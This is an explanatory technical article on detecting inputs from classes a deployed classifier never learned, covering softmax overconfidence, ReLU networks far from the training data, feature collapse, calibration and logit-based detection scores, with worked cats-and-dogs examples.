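# Detecting a new class in a deployed classifier's inputs with uncertainty measures

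## Noticing a class the classifier never learned

A classifier assigns each input one label from a fixed list. Its developers choose the list and train the classifier on labelled examples of every class on it. After deployment, the classifier may receive inputs from classes that are not on the list. A clinic may see a disease that no one had described when the developers gathered their records, or a wildlife camera may photograph a species that has just moved into the valley. The classifier still gives these inputs labels from its list, so every such label is wrong. An uncertainty measure is a number, computed for each input, that indicates how much to trust the classifier's label. Engineers use these measures to notice a new class before anyone has labelled an example of it.

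Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift*, begin with a system that recognises diseases from their clinical signs. Disease frequencies change all the time, and statisticians have standard corrections for that. These corrections fail when a disease absent from the training records, such as COVID-19, appears. The system can only label each COVID-19 patient with a disease it was trained on. Because these patients share symptoms, their records resemble one another and form a new-class cluster, which is a group of inputs from a class absent in training that lie close together, either in the raw measurements or in the numbers that the classifier computes from them.

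Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues (2020) simulated a new class using handwritten digits in *Detection of Data Drift and Outliers Affecting Machine Learning Model Performance*. They left one digit out of the training set, trained a classifier on the other nine, and then mixed images of the missing digit into its inputs. A classifier trained without zeros can only label a zero as one of the other nine digits, so it misclassifies every zero.

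### From an input to a set of probabilities

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, describe a classifier as a feature extractor followed by a prediction head. A photograph enters as a grid of pixel values. The feature extractor, usually many layers of a neural network, turns the grid into a much shorter list of numbers. These are the features, the values in the network's last hidden layer. The head holds one set of weights for each known class. It multiplies the features by those weights, adds up the products and a constant, and so produces one raw score per class, the logit. The softmax function then converts the logits $z_1, \dots, z_k$ into probabilities:

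$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_k}}$$

The exponential makes every score positive, and dividing by the total makes the scores sum to one. The classifier predicts the class with the largest probability, and that probability is its softmax confidence.

Suppose a classifier's only features are two measurements of each photograph, so every animal is a point in the plane. Cats scatter around (−2, 0) and dogs around (2, 0), in round bell-shaped clouds with a standard deviation of one, and the training set contains equally many of each. The best classifier for these data has a cat logit of −2*x*₁ and a dog logit of 2*x*₁, where *x*₁ is the first measurement. An animal at (1, 0) gets logits of −2 and 2. Their exponentials are 0.135 and 7.389, so the probability of "dog" is 7.389 / 7.524, or 0.98.

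Rabbits now appear, scattered around (3, 5), where the training set had no animals. The classifier gives a rabbit at the centre of that cluster logits of −6 and 6 and labels it a dog with a confidence of 0.999994. The second measurement, which sets rabbits apart, has no effect on the logits because it never helped to tell cats from dogs.

A softmax classifier has weights, and therefore logits, only for the classes it was trained on, so it divides all the probability among those classes whatever the input. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a dog-and-cat classifier that receives a picture of a monkey has to return "dog" or "cat". The probabilities cannot all be small either, since with two classes the larger one is always at least 0.5. Developers can add an "other" class, but they then need training examples for it. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues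 (2021) report that training on collected outliers can improve detection a great deal, and that the result depends on how those outliers relate to the ones the classifier encounters in deployment.

### How deployed data can differ from training data

A new class is only one way inputs can change after deployment, and the others call for different remedies. Below, *x* is an input, *y* is its correct label, and $p_s$ and $p_t$ are probabilities in the source and target data. The source data are the labelled examples used for training, and the target data are the unlabelled inputs received in deployment.

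Under covariate shift the inputs change in appearance or frequency, while the right label for any given input stays the same:

$$p_s(x) \neq p_t(x), \qquad p_s(y \mid x) = p_t(y \mid x)$$

Techapanurak and Okatani (2021), in *Practical Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods for Image Classification*, give the example of an outdoor surveillance camera whose pictures deteriorate as it ages. In the cat and dog plane, a worn lens might move both clouds of points up by one unit, so that they are centered at (−2, 1) and (2, 1).

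Under label shift the proportions of the known classes change, while the inputs within each class look the same:

$$p_s(y) \neq p_t(y), \qquad p_s(x \mid y) = p_t(x \mid y)$$

Liu and colleagues describe a pneumonia classifier trained on data from when the disease was rare, which doctors then use when it is common. In the plane, dogs might rise from half of the animals to four fifths while both clouds stay in place.

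Open-set label shift allows a new class as well. With *k* known classes, and the number *k* + 1 for the new one, the definition of Garg and colleagues requires

$$p_s(x \mid y=j) = p_t(x \mid y=j) \ \text{ for } j = 1, \dots, k, \qquad p_s(y = k+1) = 0$$

The new class makes up a share α of the target data. If α is zero, this is ordinary label shift. Otherwise the target inputs are a mixture,

$$p_t(x) = (1-\alpha)\, p_{\text{known}}(x) + \alpha\, p_{\text{new}}(x)$$

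where $p_{\text{known}}$ describes the known classes in their current proportions. A new-class cluster is the case in which $p_{\text{new}}$ occupies one compact region, as the rabbits do around (3, 5).

Each of these changes normally alters $p_t(x)$, which is all that anyone can observe without labels, so a change in the inputs is not by itself evidence of a new class. The distinction matters because the changes call for different responses. Blurrier pictures may require retraining on blurry examples, and a surplus of dogs may require correcting the probabilities, but no known label is correct for rabbits. The changes can also occur together in real deployments. *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift* (2025) studies a new class that arrives while the known classes are themselves shifting, and shows that conditions sufficient to identify the new class under label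 shift are not sufficient in this setting.

Yang and colleagues use "semantic (label) shift" to mean the arrival of new classes, so "label shift" in work on detection does not always mean a change in class proportions.

### Flagging a single input

A detector for single inputs computes a detection score for each input and compares it with a threshold. In the notation of *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026), the detector accepts an input *x* as known if its score *S*(*x*) is at least the threshold λ, and flags it otherwise. Softmax confidence can serve as *S*, and research on the problem started with it. Some other scores are higher for unfamiliar inputs, so the inequality is reversed. A stricter threshold flags more inputs from new classes, but also more from known classes.

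Researchers work on this task under several names. Yang and colleagues explain that out-of-distribution detection and open-set recognition both require a system to reject unknown classes while still classifying the known ones, whereas novelty detection requires only the rejection. Researchers use the terms loosely, though, and *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) reserves "novelty detection" for problems with a single known class.

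Two numbers dominate the published comparisons, and ten inputs are enough to show how they work. Suppose that the classifier trained without zeros receives six images of digits it was trained on and four zeros, with these (invented) softmax confidences:

| Images | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|
| Six known digits | 0.99, 0.98, 0.96, 0.93, 0.88, 0.61 |
| Four zeros | 0.97, 0.90, 0.72, 0.55 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random new-class input scores as more unusual than a random known-class input. Pairing each of the six known digits with each of the four zeros gives 24 pairs. The zero at 0.97 has lower confidence than two of the known digits, the zero at 0.90 than four, the zero at 0.72 than five and the zero at 0.55 than all six. So 17 of the 24 pairs are in the right order, and the AUROC is 0.71. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect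 separation gives 1. The curve plots the share of known-class inputs accepted against the share of new-class inputs accepted as the threshold moves through all its values, so AUROC doesn't depend on any particular threshold.

FPR@95 does depend on a threshold, which evaluators set so that the detector accepts 95% of known-class inputs. They then measure the share of new-class inputs that it also accepts. These count as false positives because the field treats known-class inputs as the positives. Accepting five of the six known digits would be only 83%, so the threshold has to drop to 0.61 to accept all six. Three of the four zeros then pass, giving an FPR@95 of 75%. The threshold is this low because of one untidy digit. At 0.88, only two zeros would pass.

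### Noticing a group in a batch

A hospital may first want to know whether this month's patients include a group the classifier never learned. Even a detector that is poor at judging individual inputs can be good enough for that.

Suppose a detector's threshold accepts 95% of known-class inputs and 70% of new-class inputs, and the detector flags the rest. A thousand known-class inputs would produce about 50 flags, with a standard deviation of about seven. If a hundred of the thousand came from a new class instead, the 900 known-class inputs would produce about 45 flags and the new-class inputs about 30. The total of 75 is more than three standard deviations above the expected count, which is strong evidence that the batch is unusual. The flags are still a poor guide to any particular input, because 45 of the 75 flagged inputs belong to known classes and 70 of the 100 new-class inputs aren't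 flagged. The calculation also assumes that the detector still flags 5% of known-class inputs, and a deteriorating camera could raise that rate with no new class present.

Ackerman and colleagues test whether the distribution of classifier confidence has changed over a sequence of batches. They used 100 batches of 20 confidences, kept the digit omitted from training out of the first 50 batches, and then introduced it suddenly or gradually. Because the confidences before and after the change overlap considerably, they use a separate outlier method to show the user which images look suspicious.

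A batch also shows how the inputs lie relative to one another, which a single input cannot. One animal at (3, 5) could be a peculiar dog, but forty animals around (3, 5) are unlikely to all be dogs with the same peculiarity, although a camera fault might make forty dogs look that way. According to Garg and colleagues, the main difference between the research fields is that work on out-of-distribution detection assumes no access to unlabelled data containing the new class, while methods for open-set label shift start from such data.

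### New classes close to the known ones, and distant ones

Techapanurak and Okatani imagine a phone app that recognises dog breeds. Someone points the phone at a sofa, and the app returns "Bull Terrier" with high confidence. The sofa is a distant input that doesn't interest the app's developers. A breed missing from the training set is a close input, and the developers may well want to add it to the list. For a classifier trained on older respiratory diseases, COVID-19 is more like the missing breed than the sofa.

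Techapanurak and Okatani trained networks on 20 dog breeds and treated five other breeds as new. Softmax confidence detected the new breeds with an AUROC of 0.89 when the network was pretrained on other images, but only 0.61 when it was trained from scratch. With pretrained networks, every method they compared scored close to the maximum on unrelated inputs, such as pictures of food or cars. These results are older, but the contrast still holds.

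*OpenOOD* (2022), a public test suite, defines a test set as near if only its classes differ from the training data, and far if the style of the images obviously differs too. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks, *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) counts two other collections of object photographs as near. Its far sets contain handwritten digits, street-view house numbers, textures and scenes. An image of a house number differs from a photograph of a cat both in meaning and in simple pixel statistics, so a detector can use either difference to catch it. *OpenOOD v1.5* acknowledges that for ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection with a thousand varied classes, meaning alone no longer clearly separates near from far.

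New classes that resemble the known ones can be much harder to detect than those that don't. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports results for a detector built on a model trained on images and text together. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes, the detector accepts practically no handwritten digits, but its FPR@95 is 37% on CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs of a hundred other kinds of object. With ImageNet as the known classes, its FPR@95 is 61% on a near set called NINCO, even though its AUROC is fairly high at 0.84. Krumpl and colleagues compared 21 detectors on 56 versions of one network. The category of the test set explained 34% of the variation in AUROC, more than any other factor, and the near sets were the hardest.

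A good result on street numbers is therefore weak evidence that a detector will catch a new breed or a new disease. Nor does a good result on similar classes guarantee that it will catch very different ones, because inputs that look distant to a person may not be distant for a given score. In *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), with CIFAR-100 as the known classes, softmax confidence has an AUROC of 0.78 and 0.82 on two near sets and between 0.76 and 0.79 on four far ones. The plane of cats and dogs shows how a distant class can be harder to detect. The rabbits at (3, 5) lie about five units from the centre of the nearest known cloud, yet their softmax confidence is among the highest given to dogs. If they were around (0, 1) instead, a little over two units from the centres of both clouds, a rabbit in the middle of the cluster would have a confidence of exactly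 0.5, the lowest possible with two classes.

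## Why predictions on a new class can be confident and wrong

The plane of cats and dogs is simple enough to work out the confidence at any point by hand. For two equally common Gaussian (bell-shaped) clouds with a variance of one, centred at (−2, 0) and (2, 0), Bayes' rule gives the log-odds of "dog", which is the logarithm of the probability of "dog" divided by the probability of "cat":

$$\log\frac{p(\text{dog}\mid x)}{p(\text{cat}\mid x)} = \tfrac12\left[(x_1+2)^2 + x_2^2\right] - \tfrac12\left[(x_1-2)^2 + x_2^2\right] = 4x_1$$

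The square brackets hold the squared distances from the cat centre and from the dog centre. Both contain $x_2^2$, which cancels, so only the first measurement remains. The log-odds equal the dog logit minus the cat logit, so the softmax confidence is $1/(1+e^{-4|x_1|})$.

Suppose rabbits appear as a cluster of the same round shape in one of three places, P, Q or R. The table gives the confidence at the centre of each cluster and, for comparison, at the centre of the dog cloud. The last column is the AUROC of a detector that uses softmax confidence to tell the whole cluster from the cats and dogs.

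| Cluster | Centre | Log-odds of "dog" | Confidence at the centre | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (6, 0) | 24 | 0.99999999996 | 0.002 |
| Q | (0, 6) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.86 |
| R | (2, 6) | 8 | 0.9997 | 0.50 |
| Dogs | (2, 0) | 8 | 0.9997 | – |

Cluster P lies on the far side of the dogs from the cats. Almost every rabbit there gets a higher confidence than almost every cat or dog, so a detector that flags low confidence does far worse than chance. Cluster Q sits on the decision boundary, the line where the two labels are equally probable, so softmax confidence detects it fairly well. Detection isn't perfect because an animal at (0, 0), halfway between the two clouds, also has a confidence of 0.5 and may be a cat or dog that is hard to classify.

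Cluster R lies directly above the dogs. Its rabbits have the same distribution of first measurements as the dogs, and therefore the same distribution of confidences, so the AUROC is 0.50. Fewer than one dog in 65 million lies as far from the dog centre as the middle of R, yet the two points have the same logits. They therefore have the same confidence, and no other score computed from the logits can separate them either.

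Confidence in this example depends on which side of the boundary an input falls on and how far it is from the boundary, not on how close it is to the training data. The arithmetic is correct, because if an animal at R had to be either a cat or a dog, "dog" would be about 3,000 times more probable, but the assumption that it must be one of the two is wrong.

### Training fixes the probabilities only where there were data

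The classifier with log-odds of 4*x*₁ is the best one for cats and dogs, but a finite training set cannot single it out. Consider a second classifier with log-odds

$$4x_1 - 16\max(0,\; x_2 - 5)$$

The extra term is zero for every animal whose second measurement is below 5. Only about one cat or dog in 3.5 million exceeds that, so a training set of ten thousand animals would almost certainly contain no such animal. The two classifiers then give identical probabilities on every training example, so their training losses are identical too. At the centre of R, the first has log-odds of 8 and the second −8. Both are 0.9997 confident, but one labels the rabbit a dog and the other labels it a cat.

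*A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022) divides the space of inputs into the region that the training data cover and everything outside it. Training can teach a classifier the label probabilities inside that region. Even unlimited training data from inside the region can't determine the probabilities outside it, unless one assumes that the two parts resemble each other. The paper's example is a chatbot for weather questions, whose users can type anything.

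They then ask what a cautious classifier should output outside the region, if the true label probabilities there could be anything. Suppose the penalty is the logarithmic loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the right label. A confidence of 0.9997 in "dog" costs almost nothing if the right label is "dog", but costs 8 if it is "cat". Equal probabilities cost 0.69 either way, and any departure from them makes the worst case worse. With *K* classes, and π(*x*) for the probability that the input belongs to the region covered by training, the best cautious answer is

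$$p(y\mid x) = \pi(x)\,p_{\text{train}}(y\mid x) + \bigl(1-\pi(x)\bigr)\frac{1}{K}$$

An ordinary classifier outputs only $p_{\text{train}}(y\mid x)$, even in regions with no training data to support it. It has no estimate of π(*x*), and Liu, Padhy and colleagues argue that a good estimate requires some measure of the distance between the input and the training data. The usual output layer of a neural network computes confidence from the position of the features relative to the decision boundaries, as in the plane, so it doesn't provide such a measure.

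The rule is deliberately pessimistic. Liu, Padhy and colleagues point out that equal probabilities make less sense when a new class is closely related to a known one, as pickup trucks are to trucks. No known label is right for a class such as the rabbits, so equal probabilities are not correct there either, but they are the most uncertain output a softmax can give.

### ReLU networks far from the training data

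Although training leaves the probabilities undetermined far from the data, they are almost always extreme there for a large family of neural networks. These networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. The term max(0, *x*₂ − 5) above is a single ReLU.

A ReLU network first multiplies its inputs by weights and adds constants, then applies the ReLU to each result, and repeats this layer by layer. Each unit is either off, with an output of zero, or on, with an output equal to its input. As long as no unit switches, the whole network amounts to one set of multiplications and additions. The input space therefore splits into a finite number of regions with flat sides, and in region *l* the logits are

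$$f(x) = V^l x + a^l$$

where the matrix $V^l$ has one row of weights for each class and $a^l$ is a list of constants. The second classifier in the plane has two such regions, one on each side of the line *x*₂ = 5.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved a theorem about what happens when someone takes an input *x* and multiplies it by an ever larger number α. Suppose that no region has a matrix $V^l$ with two identical rows. Then for almost every *x* there is a class *k* whose softmax probability $p_k$ satisfies

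$$p_k(\alpha x) \to 1 \quad \text{as } \alpha \to \infty$$

So in almost every direction, the confidence in some class comes as close to 1 as one likes if the input moves far enough.

In the proof, the input moves outward along a straight line as α grows. The regions are convex, so a line that leaves one cannot return to it. There are finitely many regions, so the line must eventually enter one that it never leaves. Inside that region, every logit changes at a constant rate as α increases. Unless two classes tie for the highest rate, one logit eventually exceeds all the others by a gap that grows linearly with α, so its softmax probability approaches 1.

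The second classifier shows both steps along the line from the origin through the centre of R. At the point α(2, 6), the log-odds of "dog" are 8α until the line crosses *x*₂ = 5, and 80 − 88α for all larger α. At α = 2 the log-odds are −96, so the classifier labels an animal at (4, 12) a cat with almost complete confidence.

The words "almost every" exclude the directions in which two classes tie for the highest rate. For the first classifier, the line from the origin through Q is such a direction, and the confidence stays at 0.5 at any distance. Tilting the line by even one degree ends the tie. For example, the line from the origin through (0.1, 6) instead of (0, 6) passes through (2, 120), where the confidence is 0.9997.

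Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that fails the condition on identical rows. The theorem covers fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, and the usual forms of pooling. The more important restriction in practice is that the proof needs inputs that can grow without limit. Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so the theorem does not directly apply to images.

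Hein and colleagues multiplied the pixel values of random noise images by a growing factor until a network reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was only 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, compared with 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for street-view house numbers. Most of the scaled images had pixel values outside the valid range. When the researchers moved these values back into that range, each of the four networks still had more than 95% confidence on at least 98.7% of the images.

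Real photographs of new classes produce a milder version of the problem. A normally trained CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 0.95 on its own test images, 0.80 on house numbers and 0.76 on CIFAR-100. These differences were too small for reliable detection. A threshold that accepted 95% of known images also accepted 78% of the house numbers and 72% of the CIFAR-100 images. Hein and colleagues then trained a network to give equal probabilities to noise images, including slightly altered ones that would otherwise get high confidence. The share of accepted images dropped to 12% for house numbers but only to 71% for CIFAR-100, which is a near set. Lowering confidence in the empty parts of the input space therefore does little to help detect a new class that lies close to the known classes.

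Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, studied a case closer to medical records, in which one measurement becomes extreme while the others stay the same. They proved that softmax confidence then settles at a fixed level, as do several other uncertainty measures, including some that combine the predictions of several networks. That level need not be certainty, but beyond some point a more unusual patient no longer gets a higher uncertainty score. Their proof requires every input measurement to affect every logit in the final region. This condition fails where a decision boundary runs parallel to the direction of movement, as it does above Q.

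The softmax function alone does not cause high confidence far from the training data. Hein and colleagues also analysed radial basis function networks, in which each logit is a weighted sum of terms that shrink towards zero with distance from the training examples. Far from those examples, all the logits are close to zero, so the softmax function gives every class nearly the same probability.

Researchers have also tried to reduce overconfidence in ReLU networks by treating the weights as uncertain. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) shows that a probability distribution over the last layer's weights is enough to limit confidence far from the data. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) argue in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* that this limit can still be too high. In such a network,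 the variance of the logits grows with the square of the distance from the data. Their standard deviation therefore grows at the same rate as the logits, and the ratio between the two levels off. The extension makes the variance grow with the cube of the distance, so the standard deviation outgrows the logits and the class probabilities approach equality as the distance increases.

### Features that training did not need

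Cluster R would be a problem even if every classifier became uncertain at great distances. The classifier is confident about these rabbits because it doesn't use the second measurement, the only one that distinguishes them from dogs.

Training gives the second measurement, *x*₂, no weight. Let *y* be 1 for a dog and 0 for a cat, and let *p* be the predicted probability of "dog". The usual training procedure changes the weight on *x*₂ in proportion to the average of (*p* − *y*)*x*₂ over the training animals. If *p* depends only on *x*₁, then *x*₂ is unrelated to both *p* and *y*. Since *x*₂ averages zero in both classes, the average of (*p* − *y*)*x*₂ is also zero apart from sampling noise, and the weight stays at zero.

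In the plane, the second measurement is still one of the features, so a distance score could use it. But a deep network computes its own features, and training shapes them, like the logits, to separate the known classes. The network may give two very different inputs almost the same features if the difference between them doesn't help with that. Researchers call this feature collapse. In the plane, a feature extractor that passed on only *x*₁ would classify cats and dogs as well as before, but it would put the centre of R and the centre of the dog cloud at the same point.

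*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) includes a test much like this example, with two flattened Gaussian clouds as the known classes and a separate group of points as the unknown one. One of the models had ordinary hidden layers and an output layer that responds to distance. Its uncertainty still largely followed the decision boundary, probably because the hidden layers had discarded information that the output layer needed.

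In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) produced the same failure with photographs. They trained a ResNet-18, a convolutional network with 18 layers, on three classes from CIFAR-10: airplanes, cats and trucks. It classified about 95% of the test images correctly. They then gave it images of dogs. In a plot of the two directions in which the features varied most, the dogs almost entirely overlapped the cats. A network can separate cats from airplanes and trucks using features that indicate fur or a face, which dogs also have. Features that distinguish a cat's face from a dog's would not have helped with the three-class task.

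The researchers also tried to detect the dogs by Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features lie from the nearest class centre, allowing for the features' usual spread. The AUROC was 0.537, barely above chance. If the features of the two groups really coincide, no distance measure can separate them well.

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues trained a small network only to distinguish automobiles from trucks. It labelled dogs as trucks, with nearly the same confidences as for real trucks. No confidence threshold could have separated the dogs from the trucks, although a person could easily tell the pictures apart. This is the same failure as with cluster R, but in photographs.

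Both experiments use very few known classes, and the researchers designed them to show the failure clearly, so the results establish that it can happen but not how often it does. A network that has to distinguish a thousand classes needs many more features, and some of those will also suit a class that wasn't in its training data. This may be partly why pretraining on other images helped Techapanurak and Okatani's networks so much with new dog breeds.

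Li and colleagues tested 14 larger networks with ImageNet as the known classes, and softmax confidence accepted 66.5% of the unknown images on average at the usual 95% threshold. On photographs from ImageNet's wider collection, chosen not to overlap in meaning with the thousand known classes, softmax confidence accepted 83% with a ResNet-18 and 56% with a far larger network pretrained on images from across the internet. The improvement fits the explanation, though the two networks differ in size and design as well as training data. Li and colleagues also warn that some pretraining collections include images from classes a test later treats as new, which makes the results look better than they would be for a truly new class.

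They conclude that classifiers trained only on known classes are the wrong tool for detecting new ones. The experiments don't require so strong a conclusion. Softmax confidence detects many new classes, including cluster Q, much better than chance. But training doesn't ensure this, and we can't tell from the known classes alone whether it will work for a future class.

### Why calibration does not solve the problem

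One possible explanation is that these networks are overconfident, which engineers know how to correct. A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, it should correctly label 80% of the inputs to which it gives a confidence of 0.8. Many neural networks are not well calibrated even on known classes.

Temperature scaling is a common remedy. It divides every logit by the same positive number *T*, the temperature, before the softmax step:

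$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature *T* above 1 brings the probabilities closer together and lowers the confidence. Engineers choose the *T* that makes the probabilities best fit the labels in a validation set of examples kept out of training. The class with the largest logit stays the same, so the predicted labels and the accuracy do not change.

The classifier in the plane has the exact probabilities for cats and dogs, so it is perfectly calibrated on the known classes, but it still gives the centre of R a confidence of 0.9997. Calibration describes how well confidence matches accuracy on average over a particular population of inputs, so measuring it on a validation set of cats and dogs provides no information about rabbits.

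Raising the temperature anyway would not help a detector. With two classes, whose logits differ by *d*, the confidence is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-|d|/T}}$$

For any *T*, the confidence increases with |*d*|, so an input with a higher confidence than another at one temperature has a higher confidence at all of them. At *T* = 2 the confidence at the centre of R falls from 0.9997 to 0.982, but so does the confidence at the centre of the dog cloud. Because the order of the inputs stays the same, AUROC and FPR@95 don't change either, provided that the engineers reset the threshold to accept 95% of known inputs.

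With three or more classes, temperature can change which of two inputs has the higher confidence. An input with logits (2, 0, 0) has a confidence of 0.79, slightly above the 0.77 of an input with logits (1.2, 0, −10). At *T* = 2, the first falls to 0.58 and the second only to 0.64. Some detectors use this effect, but it does not help when a new-class input and a known one have the same logits. Hein and colleagues note that temperature also does not remove the ReLU problem, because for any fixed temperature, a large enough α still brings the confidence close to 1.

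Li and Hoiem (2020), in *Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples*, measured how well calibration carries over to unfamiliar inputs. These inputs were new kinds of a known class, so one of the network's labels was always correct. In one task, they trained a ResNet-18 to tell cats from dogs using 20 dog breeds and 9 cat breeds, and tested it on 5 other dog breeds and 3 other cat breeds. In another, they trained on faces of people aged 18 to 59 to recognise gender, and tested on younger and older people. In a third, they trained the network to sort animals into mammals, birds, fishes, and reptiles and amphibians, and tested it on species missing from training.

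The table shows the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence. Lower is better, and each arrow points from the error before temperature scaling to the error after it.

| Task | Familiar inputs | Unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs (new breeds) | 0.010 → 0.004 | 0.078 → 0.060 |
| Faces (new ages) | 0.013 → 0.004 | 0.109 → 0.087 |
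| Animal groups (new species) | 0.048 → 0.012 | 0.187 → 0.118 |

Temperature scaling removed about two thirds to three quarters of the error on familiar inputs, but only 20% to 37% of it on unfamiliar ones. It is still worth doing because it made the probabilities more accurate on both. But the remaining error was roughly ten times as large on unfamiliar inputs as on familiar ones, or more. Li and Hoiem found that the temperature chosen on familiar data was too low for the unfamiliar data.

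A new class is a harder case than a new breed. The cat and dog network still labeled about 90% of the new-breed animals correctly, so some confidence was justified. On a new class its accuracy is zero, but its confidence cannot fall below 0.5 because there are only two known classes. If a tenth of the animals in the plane are now rabbits from cluster R, the classifier's overall accuracy drops from about 98% to 88%. Someone with labels for these animals could raise the temperature until the average confidence was also 88%, but that would lower the confidence of predictions for both dogs and rabbits.

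Li and Hoiem also tried a temperature that rises with a separate score for how novel each input looks. They expected this to work better than a single temperature. But when they tuned it on familiar validation data, the best weight for the novelty score was usually zero, and the method performed about the same as ordinary temperature scaling. On the faces, it became the best method they tested, but only after they included unfamiliar examples in the tuning data.

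## Scoring uncertainty from one model's outputs

Engineers can compute several detection scores from a classifier's logits, including softmax confidence. The classifier already computes the logits to choose a label, so each score adds only a few operations per class. These scores don't require retraining, stored training data or examples of unknown inputs.

### Six formulas

In the table, $z_i$ are the logits, $p_i$ are the softmax probabilities, and $p_{(1)}, p_{(2)}, \dots$ are the same probabilities sorted from largest to smallest.

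| Score | Formula | What it measures | Value that suggests a new class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | $p_{(1)}$ | How probable the best label is, if one of the known labels must be right | Low |
| Entropy | $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$ | How widely the probability is spread over the known classes | High |
| Margin | $p_{(1)} - p_{(2)}$ | How far the best label is ahead of the runner-up | Low |
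| GEN | $\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_{(m)}^{\gamma}\,(1-p_{(m)})^{\gamma}$ | How far the *M* largest probabilities are from complete certainty | High |
| Maximum logit | $\max_i z_i$ | How high the raw score of the best class is | Low |
| Log-sum-exp (negative energy) | $\log \sum_i e^{z_i}$ | How high the raw scores of the known classes are, taken together | Low |

Softmax confidence, margin and entropy can rank inputs differently. Suppose a classifier with eleven classes gives its top label a probability of 0.6 on each of two inputs. On the first, one other label has the remaining 0.4, so the entropy is 0.67 and the margin is 0.2. On the second, the other ten labels have 0.04 each, so the entropy is 1.59 and the margin is 0.56. The second input is more uncertain by entropy, but the first is more uncertain by margin, and softmax confidence is the same for both.

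*GEN* (Liu, Lochman and Zach, 2023) introduces generalized entropy, a score designed to react strongly to small departures from certainty. With the paper's usual exponent, γ = 0.1, a class with a probability of 0.01 adds 0.63 to generalized entropy, out of a maximum of 0.87 for any class, but only 0.05 to ordinary entropy. This sensitivity is a problem when there are many classes. Even a probability of one in ten billion adds 0.1, so nine hundred such classes would add 90 and outweigh all the others. For ImageNet's thousand classes, the paper therefore uses only the hundred largest probabilities.

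*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) lists another uncertainty measure, the collision entropy, $-\log\sum_i p_i^2$, which ranks inputs in the same order as the older Gini coefficient, $1-\sum_i p_i^2$. *A Data-Driven Measure of Relative Uncertainty for Misclassification Detection* (Dadalto, Romanelli and colleagues, 2023) points out that both Shannon's entropy and the Gini coefficient are very low for an overconfident prediction, even when it is wrong. That paper studies mistakes on known classes, but the point applies equally to inputs from new classes.

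### What the softmax function discards

The last two scores in the table use the logits directly. For example, suppose one input has logits (8, 2, 1) and another has logits (3, −3, −4), which are each five lower. The softmax function divides by the total, so this common difference cancels, and both inputs have a confidence of 0.9966, an entropy of 0.025, a margin of 0.994 and the same GEN sum. But their maximum logits are 8 and 3, and their log-sum-exp values are 8.003 and 3.003. Users of an online service that returns only probabilities cannot recover this difference.

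Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed the log-sum-exp as a detection score. They borrow the name "energy" from physics for the same quantity with a minus sign, so that familiar inputs have low energy. Softmax confidence is related to it by

$$\log p_{(1)} = \max_i z_i - \log\sum_i e^{z_i}$$

For the first input above, this is 8 − 8.003. Both terms on the right tend to be larger for known inputs than for unknown ones, and subtracting one from the other cancels most of that difference. For example, a network trained on CIFAR-10 gave confidences of 1.0 to a CIFAR-10 photograph and 0.99 to an image of a house number, while their log-sum-exp values were 11.19 and 7.11.

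Liu, Owens and colleagues also argue that energy is aligned with the density of the inputs, meaning how common inputs of that kind are in the known data, because training lowers the energy of the training examples. The argument is partly right. A training step on an example with the correct class *y* raises that class's logit in proportion to $1-p_y$, and lowers every other logit in proportion to its own probability. If the step acts on the logits directly, the log-sum-exp changes in proportion to

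$$p_y - \sum_i p_i^2$$

which is never negative when the correct class is already the most probable. With probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 it is 0.14. So training does tend to lower the energy of examples the classifier gets right. But adding the same number to all the logits of an input does not change the training loss. The loss therefore doesn't determine how high the logits should be overall, least of all for inputs unlike any in the training set.

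In the plane of cats and dogs, this freedom decides whether energy works. The classifier used so far has logits of −2*x*₁ and 2*x*₁. A second classifier could use, as the logit for each class, minus half the squared distance from that class's centre. The dog logit minus the cat logit is still 4*x*₁, so the two classifiers give every animal the same probabilities, and no labelled data set could show which is better. Their log-sum-exp values are very different:

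| Point | Logits ±2*x*₁ | Logits from squared distances |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of the dogs, (2, 0) | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| Centre of P, (6, 0) | 12.0 | −8.0 |
| Centre of Q, (0, 6) | 0.7 | −19.3 |
| Centre of R, (2, 6) | 4.0 | −18.0 |

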